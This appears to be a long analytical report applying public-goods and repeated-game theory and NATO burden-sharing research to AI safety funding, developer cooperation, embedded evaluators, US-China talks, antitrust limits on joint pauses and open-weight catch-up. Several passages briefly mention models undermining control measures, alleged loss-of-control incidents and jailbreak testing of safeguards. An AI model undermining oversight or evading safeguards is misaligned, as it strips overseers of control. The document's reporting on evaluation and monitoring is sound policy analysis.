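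Anthropic gained roughly $190 billion in market value on 30 November, but this is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. The delay could just as well have lowered the share price, and the encryption news more than made up for it. If investors did reward the delay with even 1% of the gain, that was worth more to shareholders than a 0.1-point cut in the risk of extinction would be, but a rival's board would be unwise to rely on getting the same reward.

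Self-protection is the best-supported explanation for most of what both companies did, because it fits the timing of OpenAI's pauses and how Anthropic used its delay. The rest could reflect public spirit or concern for reputation, which are hard to tell apart because either would lead a company to make a sacrifice and announce it. If Anthropic extended its delay in January, that would be better evidence about its motives, particularly if it had finished its security work by then and Google were still releasing new models.

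## Who carries the burden when actors differ in size

A country may pay for safety work because it gains more than the work costs, but it cannot charge everyone else who benefits. Olson therefore expected that in small groups, the member that values the shared good most would pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, while the others would pay less than their share or nothing. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", although it requires no ill will.

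Suppose G units of safety effort are worth 100 × √G to a large actor and 60 × √G to a small one, and each unit costs 1. The large actor stops at 2,500 units, where the value of another unit to it, 50/√G, equals the cost. The small actor would have provided 900 units alone, but once 2,500 exist, another unit is worth only 30/50, or 0.6, to it, so it contributes nothing. The small actor ends up with a net benefit of 3,000, compared with 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500 for the large one, even though it values safety less.

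The best level for the pair is 6,400 units, where 80/√G equals 1. Whether both would agree to it depends on how they divide the cost.

| Arrangement | Units | Large actor pays | Small actor pays | Large actor's gain | Small actor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses separately | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| They split the whole cost in proportion to benefit | 6,400 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
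| They split only the cost of the extra 3,900 units that way | 6,400 | 4,938 | 1,462 | 3,062 | 3,338 |

The small actor would refuse to split the whole cost in proportion to benefit, because it would lose 600 compared with free-riding. Splitting only the cost of the extra units leaves both actors better off, though the large actor still pays for the first 2,500 units alone.

The large actor could threaten to provide nothing. If the small actor believed the threat, it would provide its 900 units, and the large actor would get 3,000 without contributing. But with 900 units in place, the large actor would still gain by adding 1,600 more. The small actor can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the threat.

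### NATO in 1964

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances. If NATO's forces deter the Soviet Union from attacking any member, every member benefits from every other member's army. A small ally protected for free can spend more of its own income on other things. They also noted that large allies are in a weak bargaining position. An American threat to disarm would not be credible, because disarming would risk the United States' own independence. Even a successful threat would gain it only the few extra troops a small ally could supply.

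Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that countries with larger economies would spend larger shares of their income on defence. To test this, they ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP) in 1964 and by the percentage of GNP they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49, high enough that it was unlikely to arise by chance. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635. Differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

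The result depends heavily on two countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% of its GNP on defence, the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser mentioned that Portugal was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which served a purely national aim. The 1964 correlation rises to about 0.73 without Portugal and falls to about 0.36 without the United States, which is too low to rule out chance among 13 countries.

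Their best evidence came from a part of NATO with a different payment rule. Members split the cost of shared depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, so each paid only part of the cost of anything extra. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and countries with larger national incomes tended to pay a smaller share of that income (a correlation of −0.538). Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States for each dollar of national income. The payment rule was probably not the only cause, because the facilities were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host country's property.

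Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that telling small allies to pay their fair share is unlikely to work, because small allies are following their national interests just as large ones are. They also concluded that some disagreement among allies may help, because a country that distrusts its neighbours keeps a larger army for its own reasons, which also benefits the alliance.

They also made an exception for countries in extreme danger, which may not cut their own effort at all as their allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew.

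### Later tests

Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, reviewed later tests of the link between allies' size and defence spending and found almost no significant correlation after 1966, except in 1973. The usual explanation is that NATO changed its strategy. Until 1967, it relied mainly on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which could protect Denmark and Italy at the same time. It then adopted "flexible response", which relied more on conventional forces. A tank division in Germany does little to protect Norway, so each ally had more reason to pay for its own forces.

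Economists therefore stopped treating defence as a single shared good and adopted a "joint product" model, in which the same spending produces deterrence for everyone, protection that is strongest near the forces, and benefits for one country alone, such as disaster relief. The larger the share of benefits that an ally can get only by paying for them, the less it free-rides.

To test this model, researchers compared each ally's share of NATO's military spending with a rough estimate of its share of the benefit, the average of its shares of NATO's total GDP, population and exposed borders. Spending broadly matched benefits in most of the years tested between 1965 and 1999. Sandler and Shimizu found that the match disappeared after 2002, as NATO took on new members and distant missions such as the war in Afghanistan. In their data, the old link between size and military spending reappeared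 only in 2010. When they added peacekeeping and foreign aid to military spending, the link appeared from 2004.

A weakness of these tests is that a superpower may have a large defence budget because it has interests on every continent, not because it is paying for its allies. The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank that has long criticised allied "cheap-riding", calculated that since about 1960 the United States has accounted for an average of 36% of its and its allies' combined GDP but more than 61% of their combined military spending. Some of the extra spending went on wars and bases that the allies had not asked for.

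Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in spending instead of levels. For each smaller ally, they estimated how much its military spending grew when American spending grew by 1%, and how much it grew when Soviet spending rose 1% faster than American spending. They counted an ally as a free-rider if these two responses added up to less than 1%.

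By this measure, the vast majority of the smaller allies free-rode between 1956 and 1988, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the middle-sized ones. Geography mattered more than size. Excluding Portugal, again an outlier, allies free-rode less if they bordered a Warsaw Pact country or were within 150 miles of one by sea, and more if their capitals were far from Moscow. The 1% threshold is strict, since an ally that raised its budget by 0.9% in response to a 1% American rise would still fall below it if it ignored the Soviet Union.

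Research on other alliances gives limited support to Olson's prediction about size. Josh Alley found that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual in alliances (summarised in Statecraft Lab, 2021). *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* found that countries in defence networks spend less mainly because cooperation makes their spending more efficient, so lower spending is not always free-riding.

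Whether smaller allies free-ride seems to depend a good deal on whether a large ally can withhold the benefit from them. Elias studied 144 American requests to local allies during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode about 45% of the time, and their likelihood of doing so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit they were asked to help provide.

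In *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*, Runje and Kotarski (2026) cite several recent studies that still find free-riding by smaller and poorer allies. Their own test, covering 1990 to 2019, found that a country's military spending rises with its GDP. This does not by itself show free-riding, because spending would also rise with GDP in a country that always spent 2% of its GDP on its military. They also cite Becker and colleagues, who found that public "shaming" of allies by American presidents often backfires, much as Olson and Zeckhauser expected.

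On balance, the NATO research gives good reason to expect underprovision, but much less reason to expect the smallest country to contribute the least. Exposure to the threat and the private benefits of spending often predict an ally's contribution better than its size does.

### What governments spend on testing AI

If Olson's prediction held for AI safety, the United States government would spend a larger share of national income on it than any other government, but the budgets of the public bodies set up to test and oversee advanced AI suggest the opposite. The amounts below are those that governments announced for these bodies' first years.

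| Body | Budget | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | about £23 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | about C$3 a year |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start up | about €3, once |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million for 2024, under its earlier name | about $0.30 |

Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of the United States', but Britain budgeted several times as much, or roughly 70 times as much relative to GDP. By 2025 its institute had more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they also enforced the AI Act and promoted European AI, so the two staffs are not directly comparable. China has no single equivalent. Its AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research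 institutes whose safety spending falls under many separate budgets.

Other countries use much of what Britain pays for. In 2024, the British institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. METR has since used it to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, and the American institute adapted a test of whether attackers can hijack agents so it would run on Inspect. The two governments also tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. A country with no testing body of its own can read the published results for free.

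Private returns may explain why Britain pays so much. Its officials see some models before release and learn what these could do to British banks and power stations. The institute also gives a country with few frontier developers some influence over decisions that American companies would otherwise make alone. Portugal's military spending in the 1960s also served a national purpose, and NATO benefited anyway. If this explanation is right, losing access to the developers' models would lead Britain to spend less, even if the global danger were unchanged.

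The table also leaves out most of what Americans contribute. The US government tests models for nuclear and cyber dangers through its defence and energy agencies, and private donors give far more than CAISI spends. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation expected to make AI safety grants in 2026 worth about $37 per million dollars of US GDP. Adding private money makes the United States look more like the large ally in Olson's theory. But these donors are not acting for the American government, and some of their grants pay for work in Britain and elsewhere. Their giving reflects where wealthy people who care about AI safety live more than how countries of different sizes behave.

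### Safety methods that smaller developers copy

The largest AI firms have published many of the methods that smaller firms use. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two actions was better. OpenAI later used this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Developers of open-weight models around the world also adopted it.

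In 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. This reduces the need for people to label harmful text. Hugging Face later published a guide to using the method with open models and tried it on one from Mistral. DeepSeek also used constitutional AI in training its V3 model, according to its technical report. Meta instead released a ready-made model, Llama Guard, in 2023, which other developers can use to screen requests and answers.

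A smaller developer that copies these methods avoids the cost of inventing them, but to use them well it still has to pay for writing principles, generating training examples and testing the result against people who try to get round the safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win customers, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that publishing a safety method does not by itself make other developers' models safe.

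DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI also illustrates that copying a method does not necessarily improve safety. DeepSeek drew on the method to have its model judge answers that have no simple check, which can make a model more useful without making it any safer. Developers have a clear commercial reason to copy this part of the method, but less reason to pay for the part that makes a model refuse a paying customer's request.

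Size does not determine who invents these methods, either. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on human preferences, which Meta used for Llama 3. Academics at ETH Zurich created the hijacking test that the American institute adapted. A small group can have the one good idea that research often depends on, but testing a frontier model before release requires access that only its developer can give. Large developers therefore carry more of the burden of testing models than of inventing methods.

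### When a small actor can demand payment

With a weakest-link good, a small actor can limit how much everyone else contributes. Suppose the large and small actors from the earlier example each guard a copy of the same model, and both receive protection equal to the lower of their two efforts. Each unit of effort still costs 1. The small actor won't provide more than 900 units, so the large one stops there too.

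At 900 units of protection, the large actor gains 2,100 and the small one 900. Raising protection by one unit now costs the pair 2, one for each actor, so the best level for the pair is 1,600, where the large actor would gain 2,400 and the small one 800. The large actor is therefore willing to pay up to 300 for the increase, and the small one will accept anything above 100. If the small actor bargains well, it can get nearly all of the pair's extra gain of 200.

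An actor that cares less about the danger can ask for more in return for cooperating, because it loses less by refusing. This gives small actors a reason to appear unconcerned, or to delay protective work they would have done anyway until someone offers to pay for it.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that if European allies appear to free-ride today, it is because they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in a Cold War bargain with the United States. On this view, the United States protected them partly in return for their restraint, and comparing defence budgets leaves out this contribution, which was valuable but cost the allies little money.

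AI could lead to similar bargains. A government that hosts large data centres, or a developer about to publish the weights of a capable model, might demand advanced chips, money or access to other countries' models in return for holding back. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a developer well outside the top three could already make such a demand.

Larger actors have options besides paying. The United States can restrict exports of advanced chips, which most smaller developers need, and a country with a large market can bar products that fail its safety tests. Elias's findings suggest that a credible threat of exclusion matters. But a country cannot exclude a careless neighbour from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe, so it has to withhold something else the neighbour wants. That works poorly against a developer that has already published its model,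 because there is nothing left to bargain over.

### When the largest contributors create the risk

The countries and firms best able to pay for AI safety are mostly the ones building the systems that make it necessary, whereas NATO's members were paying for protection against an outside enemy. A record of who paid what can therefore be misleading in the case of AI.

Suppose a large country earns 200 from its AI industry, but the industry creates an expected harm of 100 to that country and 60 to each of three small ones. The large country spends 40 on safety, which halves all of these harms and leaves it with 200 − 50 − 40 = 110. The small countries spend nothing, and the expected harm to each falls from 60 to 30.

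The small countries are free-riding if the baseline is the same industry operating without safeguards, since each gains 30 at the large country's expense. But if the baseline is a world without the industry, each has lost 30 and had no say. The second baseline is better for deciding who owes what, because the large country chose to create the danger. AI may also bring the small countries cheaper medicine or higher incomes. If those benefits were worth 40 to each, they would come out 10 ahead, although they still would not have agreed to the risk.

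Blomquist and colleagues point out that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it tends to leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. They suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group by setting and enforcing standards that serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. Such standards could make everyone safer and still burden smaller countries, for instance by making AI too expensive for a poor country's hospitals or by denying the country the chips it needs to develop its own systems.

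Small countries could then be underpaying for shared research while bearing risks that others impose on them. Asking them for money in proportion to their GDP would address only the first problem. Solving the second would require the large country in the example to spend more on safety than its own benefit justifies. If removing all the remaining harm cost another 30, the large country would pay willingly because it would save 50. If it cost 70, the large country would refuse unless the small ones paid the other 20, even though the four countries together would avoid harm worth 140.

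## When a few actors can cooperate without an enforcer

Countries or developers might all gain from an agreement to share the cost of safety work. Even without an authority to enforce it, they may keep the agreement if they expect to deal with each other again, because an actor that cheats can lose the others' cooperation later.

Robert Axelrod tested this idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) by inviting people to submit computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner of both tournaments was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It cannot outscore its opponent in any match, but it won overall because it did well with programs that would cooperate and lost little to the rest.

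Kenneth Oye applied the same reasoning to states in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). He argued that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows, partly because cheats are harder to identify and partly because stopping cooperation to punish one cheat also hurts everyone who kept the bargain.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose three developers decide in every round whether to contribute 1 unit to shared safety work. Each unit produces a benefit of 2, which the three split equally. A contributor gets back only two thirds of the unit it contributes, so nobody would contribute if there were only one round. If all three contribute, each contributes 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1.

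Now suppose the game repeats, and all of them will stop contributing for good if anyone skips a round. A developer that skips gets 4/3 from the other two developers' units and pays nothing, but it gets 0 in every later round. Let δ, the patience factor, be what a unit gained next round is worth to a developer now. Contributing in every round is then worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 4/3 when δ is at least 0.25. With N developers, the condition becomes

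δ ≥ (N − 2) / (2 × (N − 1))

Ten developers need more patience, with δ at least 0.44, because a developer that doesn't contribute still collects 1.8 from the other nine. Enough patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the others to contribute nothing, its best choice is also to contribute nothing, however patient it is.

Cooperation also depends on the chance that the game will end. If δ is 0.9 and each round has a 60% chance of being the last, a unit promised for next round is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 now. That is enough to sustain cooperation among three developers but not among ten. At the same δ, three developers could still cooperate with up to a 72% chance that each round is the last, and ten with up to about 51%.

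A developer or country so far ahead in AI that nobody could catch up would no longer need the others' contributions, and the others could not punish it. Those who believe such a lead is close therefore have less reason to cooperate now.

Skipping safety work may also give a developer the lead. With patience of 0.9 and no other risk of the game ending, steady cooperation is worth 10, while skipping brings 4/3 immediately. If skipping also brings a one-in-ten chance of a decisive lead, a developer will skip when it values that lead at more than about 87. A developer that fears losing control of the resulting system will value the lead less.

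### When cheating is hard to see

The calculation so far assumes that everyone sees a missed contribution immediately. Suppose instead that the others have only some probability of noticing a cheater each round, and that the cheater keeps collecting its gain until they do. The table shows how high that probability must be for cooperation to remain worthwhile.

| Effective patience | Three developers | Ten developers |
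|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 53% |
| 0.36 | 59% | Not possible |

Patient developers can cooperate even when monitoring is very poor. Developers that expect their interaction to end soon need much better monitoring, and in a large group even perfect monitoring may not be enough.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If a developer's patience is 0.9 over one month, it is 0.73 over three months and 0.28 over a year. Ten such developers could cooperate if they reliably caught cheating within three months, but not if it took them a year.

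Monitoring can also produce false accusations. Suppose three developers with patience of 0.9 have a 10% chance in each round of wrongly deciding that one of them has cheated. If they then stop contributing for good, the value of cooperating falls from 10 to about 5.3. If they stop for only one round, the value falls to about 9.2, and the threat of losing that round still deters cheating. Short punishments therefore suit developers that cannot be sure what their rivals are doing.

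### Cooperation by part of the group

A group can provide a shared good without every member contributing. In *Collective Action* (1982), Russell Hardin looked for the smallest subgroup whose members would gain by providing the good even if everyone else contributed nothing. In the game with ten developers, that subgroup has six members. Each of the six contributes 1 and receives 12/10, or 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2, while each of the other four receives 1.2 without contributing.

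Duncan Snidal used this point in 1985 to criticise the view that international cooperation needs one dominant state. He argued that a few states could together do what the dominant one had done. This is easier if outsiders don't dilute the benefit. Suppose a state gives up 1 unit to contribute, and each contribution is worth 0.4 units to every state. If any three states contribute, each of them gains a net 0.2 units, whether the world has ten states or 190.

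However, a subgroup that barely gains from cooperating is fragile. Each of the six developers gets 0.2 a round by staying in, but would get 1.0 in the round it left. Cooperation therefore requires patience of at least 0.8, compared with 0.57 for a subgroup of eight and 0.44 for all ten. Six may be too few if the outsiders also take customers from the contributors.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

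Developers that want to slow down together first need to know whether their rivals have slowed down. Amodei made this the first step of the plan he published on 12 September 2026. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

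Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and on the same day Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed their posts and those of Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The letter called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depended on their findings.

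On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. The company had earlier sought much more control over publication. Its other evaluators have less access, and one of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

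OpenAI took a month longer and offered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
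- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Goodfire is to study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

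Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the work and the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He is right about the terms announced so far, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without the company's permission.

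By early December, Anthropic had largely delivered what it promised, though with only one evaluator, and OpenAI had delivered temporary investigations. Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have announced anything comparable. Google's leaders were discussing an industry standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*), but Kumari found that much of the testing at all three companies was still in-house (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

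Altman's quick reply is weak evidence that reciprocity works, though it resembles tit for tat. Anthropic did not threaten to remove METR if its rivals failed to follow, so they would have lost nothing by waiting. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. It linked the assessments to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, and California sued the company that same week over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

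The evaluators may matter more for the monitoring they make possible. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. This would also limit how long a developer could cheat unnoticed. OpenAI's pilots are shorter and examine alignment and safeguards, so a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI had slowed its training.

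Access alone does not guarantee detection either. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Evaluators checking a slowdown would have a simpler question to answer, but they would still have to find any training that a company wanted to hide.

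### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments face the same problem and have no court above them. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration often uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to systems far more capable than people. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

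Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out the American aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

The clearest result so far is oral. Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supported the idea but warned that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.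 An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds might satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

That promise is hard to monitor, since neither army is likely to let the other watch how it makes decisions. An incident channel would be easier to sustain. If an American agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a prompt warning could keep China from treating it as a deliberate attack, which would benefit both countries. Like the short punishments in the game, the channel would reduce the damage from false accusations. But neither government could use it to check whether the other had slowed its AI development, and the leaders have announced no agreement to slow down. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

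Regular meetings still help, because a government that expects another summit has more to lose by breaking its word. The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. Judging by Katzke and Futerman's argument about mutual restraint, even modest trust could be enough for a treaty if both governments saw the dangers as the two researchers do. Neither government has yet said publicly that it does.

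### Why American firms cannot simply agree to slow down

Courts can enforce agreements between American developers, but they may punish an agreement to slow down instead. In June 2026, Anthropic came close to a conditional commitment, writing that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained why the company's lawyers might advise against such a deal.

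Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group. A joint pause, in which competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products, takes the same form as the production cuts in Olson's first example, even if its purpose is different.

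The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
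| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |

Developers can lawfully copy each other's restraint as long as each decides alone, but cooperation in a repeated game is more likely to last if they also notify each other, verify compliance and penalise cheating. Felstead points out that these measures would help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. METR, which already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, resembles the common auditor in the table, but its announced role is to assess their models and practices, not to order pauses.

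A court might not accept safety as a defence, even if it did weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because the law assumes that competition is good for the public. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. But a company could find out only by risking years of litigation and damages of three times the harm it was found to have caused.

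Felstead proposes two remedies. First, the Justice Department and the FTC could explain when they would weigh the merits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. They had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. This remedy is quicker, but state attorneys general and private parties could still sue. Second, Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear, but Felstead saw no sign that Congress would act soon.

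He opposes a general exemption from antitrust law because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. A narrower exception could allow only pauses that an independent test triggers and that end once the developers meet a published safety standard. This would make it harder for developers to use a pause just to keep prices high or hold back a smaller rival.

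## What happens as more developers reach the frontier

An agreement between the leading developers covers only the companies that can build the most capable models today. Others usually catch up within months, partly by using what the leaders have learned. Each company that catches up is one more that could cause an accident, and it may also shorten the lead that lets the company in front slow down.

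### How capability spreads

When a developer publishes a better training method, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Employees who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which large training runs failed and why. For example, Amodei and Anthropic's other founders had worked at OpenAI.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that is behind can send a stronger model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers, paying for the answers but not for the research behind them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese laboratories owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. A developer can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning its model writes out before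 answering. A distilled model may also lack some of the original's abilities. When the British and American testing institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it was far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested distillation as a possible reason.

An open-weight release spreads a capability fastest, because others can run the model without training anything. Users can keep their data private, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights. But besides being unable to recall the model, the developer can no longer monitor its users, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

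Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper, though estimates of how fast vary enormously. Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took less than a sixth of that and scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability. If the two had scored the same, the computation needed to reach that score would have halved about every eight months.

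Another pair of models implies a much faster rate. In May 2025, a new version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the computing. The computing needed would then halve every month and fall by a factor of 16 million in two years. The comparison mixes progress over time with differences between the two companies, including anything DeepSeek learned from other developers' models. A halving time of eight months is more believable as a general rate, but it also comes from a single pair of models, and the FLOP figures are estimates.

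### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the best evidence of how quickly other developers catch up, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

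These figures probably understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

AISI compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Open-weight models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the narrowing did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made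 in April 2026.

In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's lag was at the upper end of that range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag for general capability in December, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | Period | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
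| Epoch AI, general capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general capability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because the tests and dates differ so much, the measurements do not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking overall.

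### How many developers have arrived

The number of frontier developers depends heavily on the score used as the threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index. By late May 2026, at least five other developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba) had models that scored 150 or higher, and Z.ai was just short at 149.9. Raising the threshold to 155 excludes Moonshot and Alibaba, leaving the four American companies. The scores are uncertain by several points, so companies near the threshold could fall on either side of it.

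The group of frontier developers is similarly small when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, also known as xAI) as the largest frontier developers.

More developers cross a fixed training-compute threshold every year. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and Epoch AI has warned that regulators using a fixed threshold must either raise it over time or deal with a large number of models. The threshold can also miss capable models. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, fell below it with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, higher than the 126 scored by GPT-4, which was above the threshold.

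### What a lead can pay for

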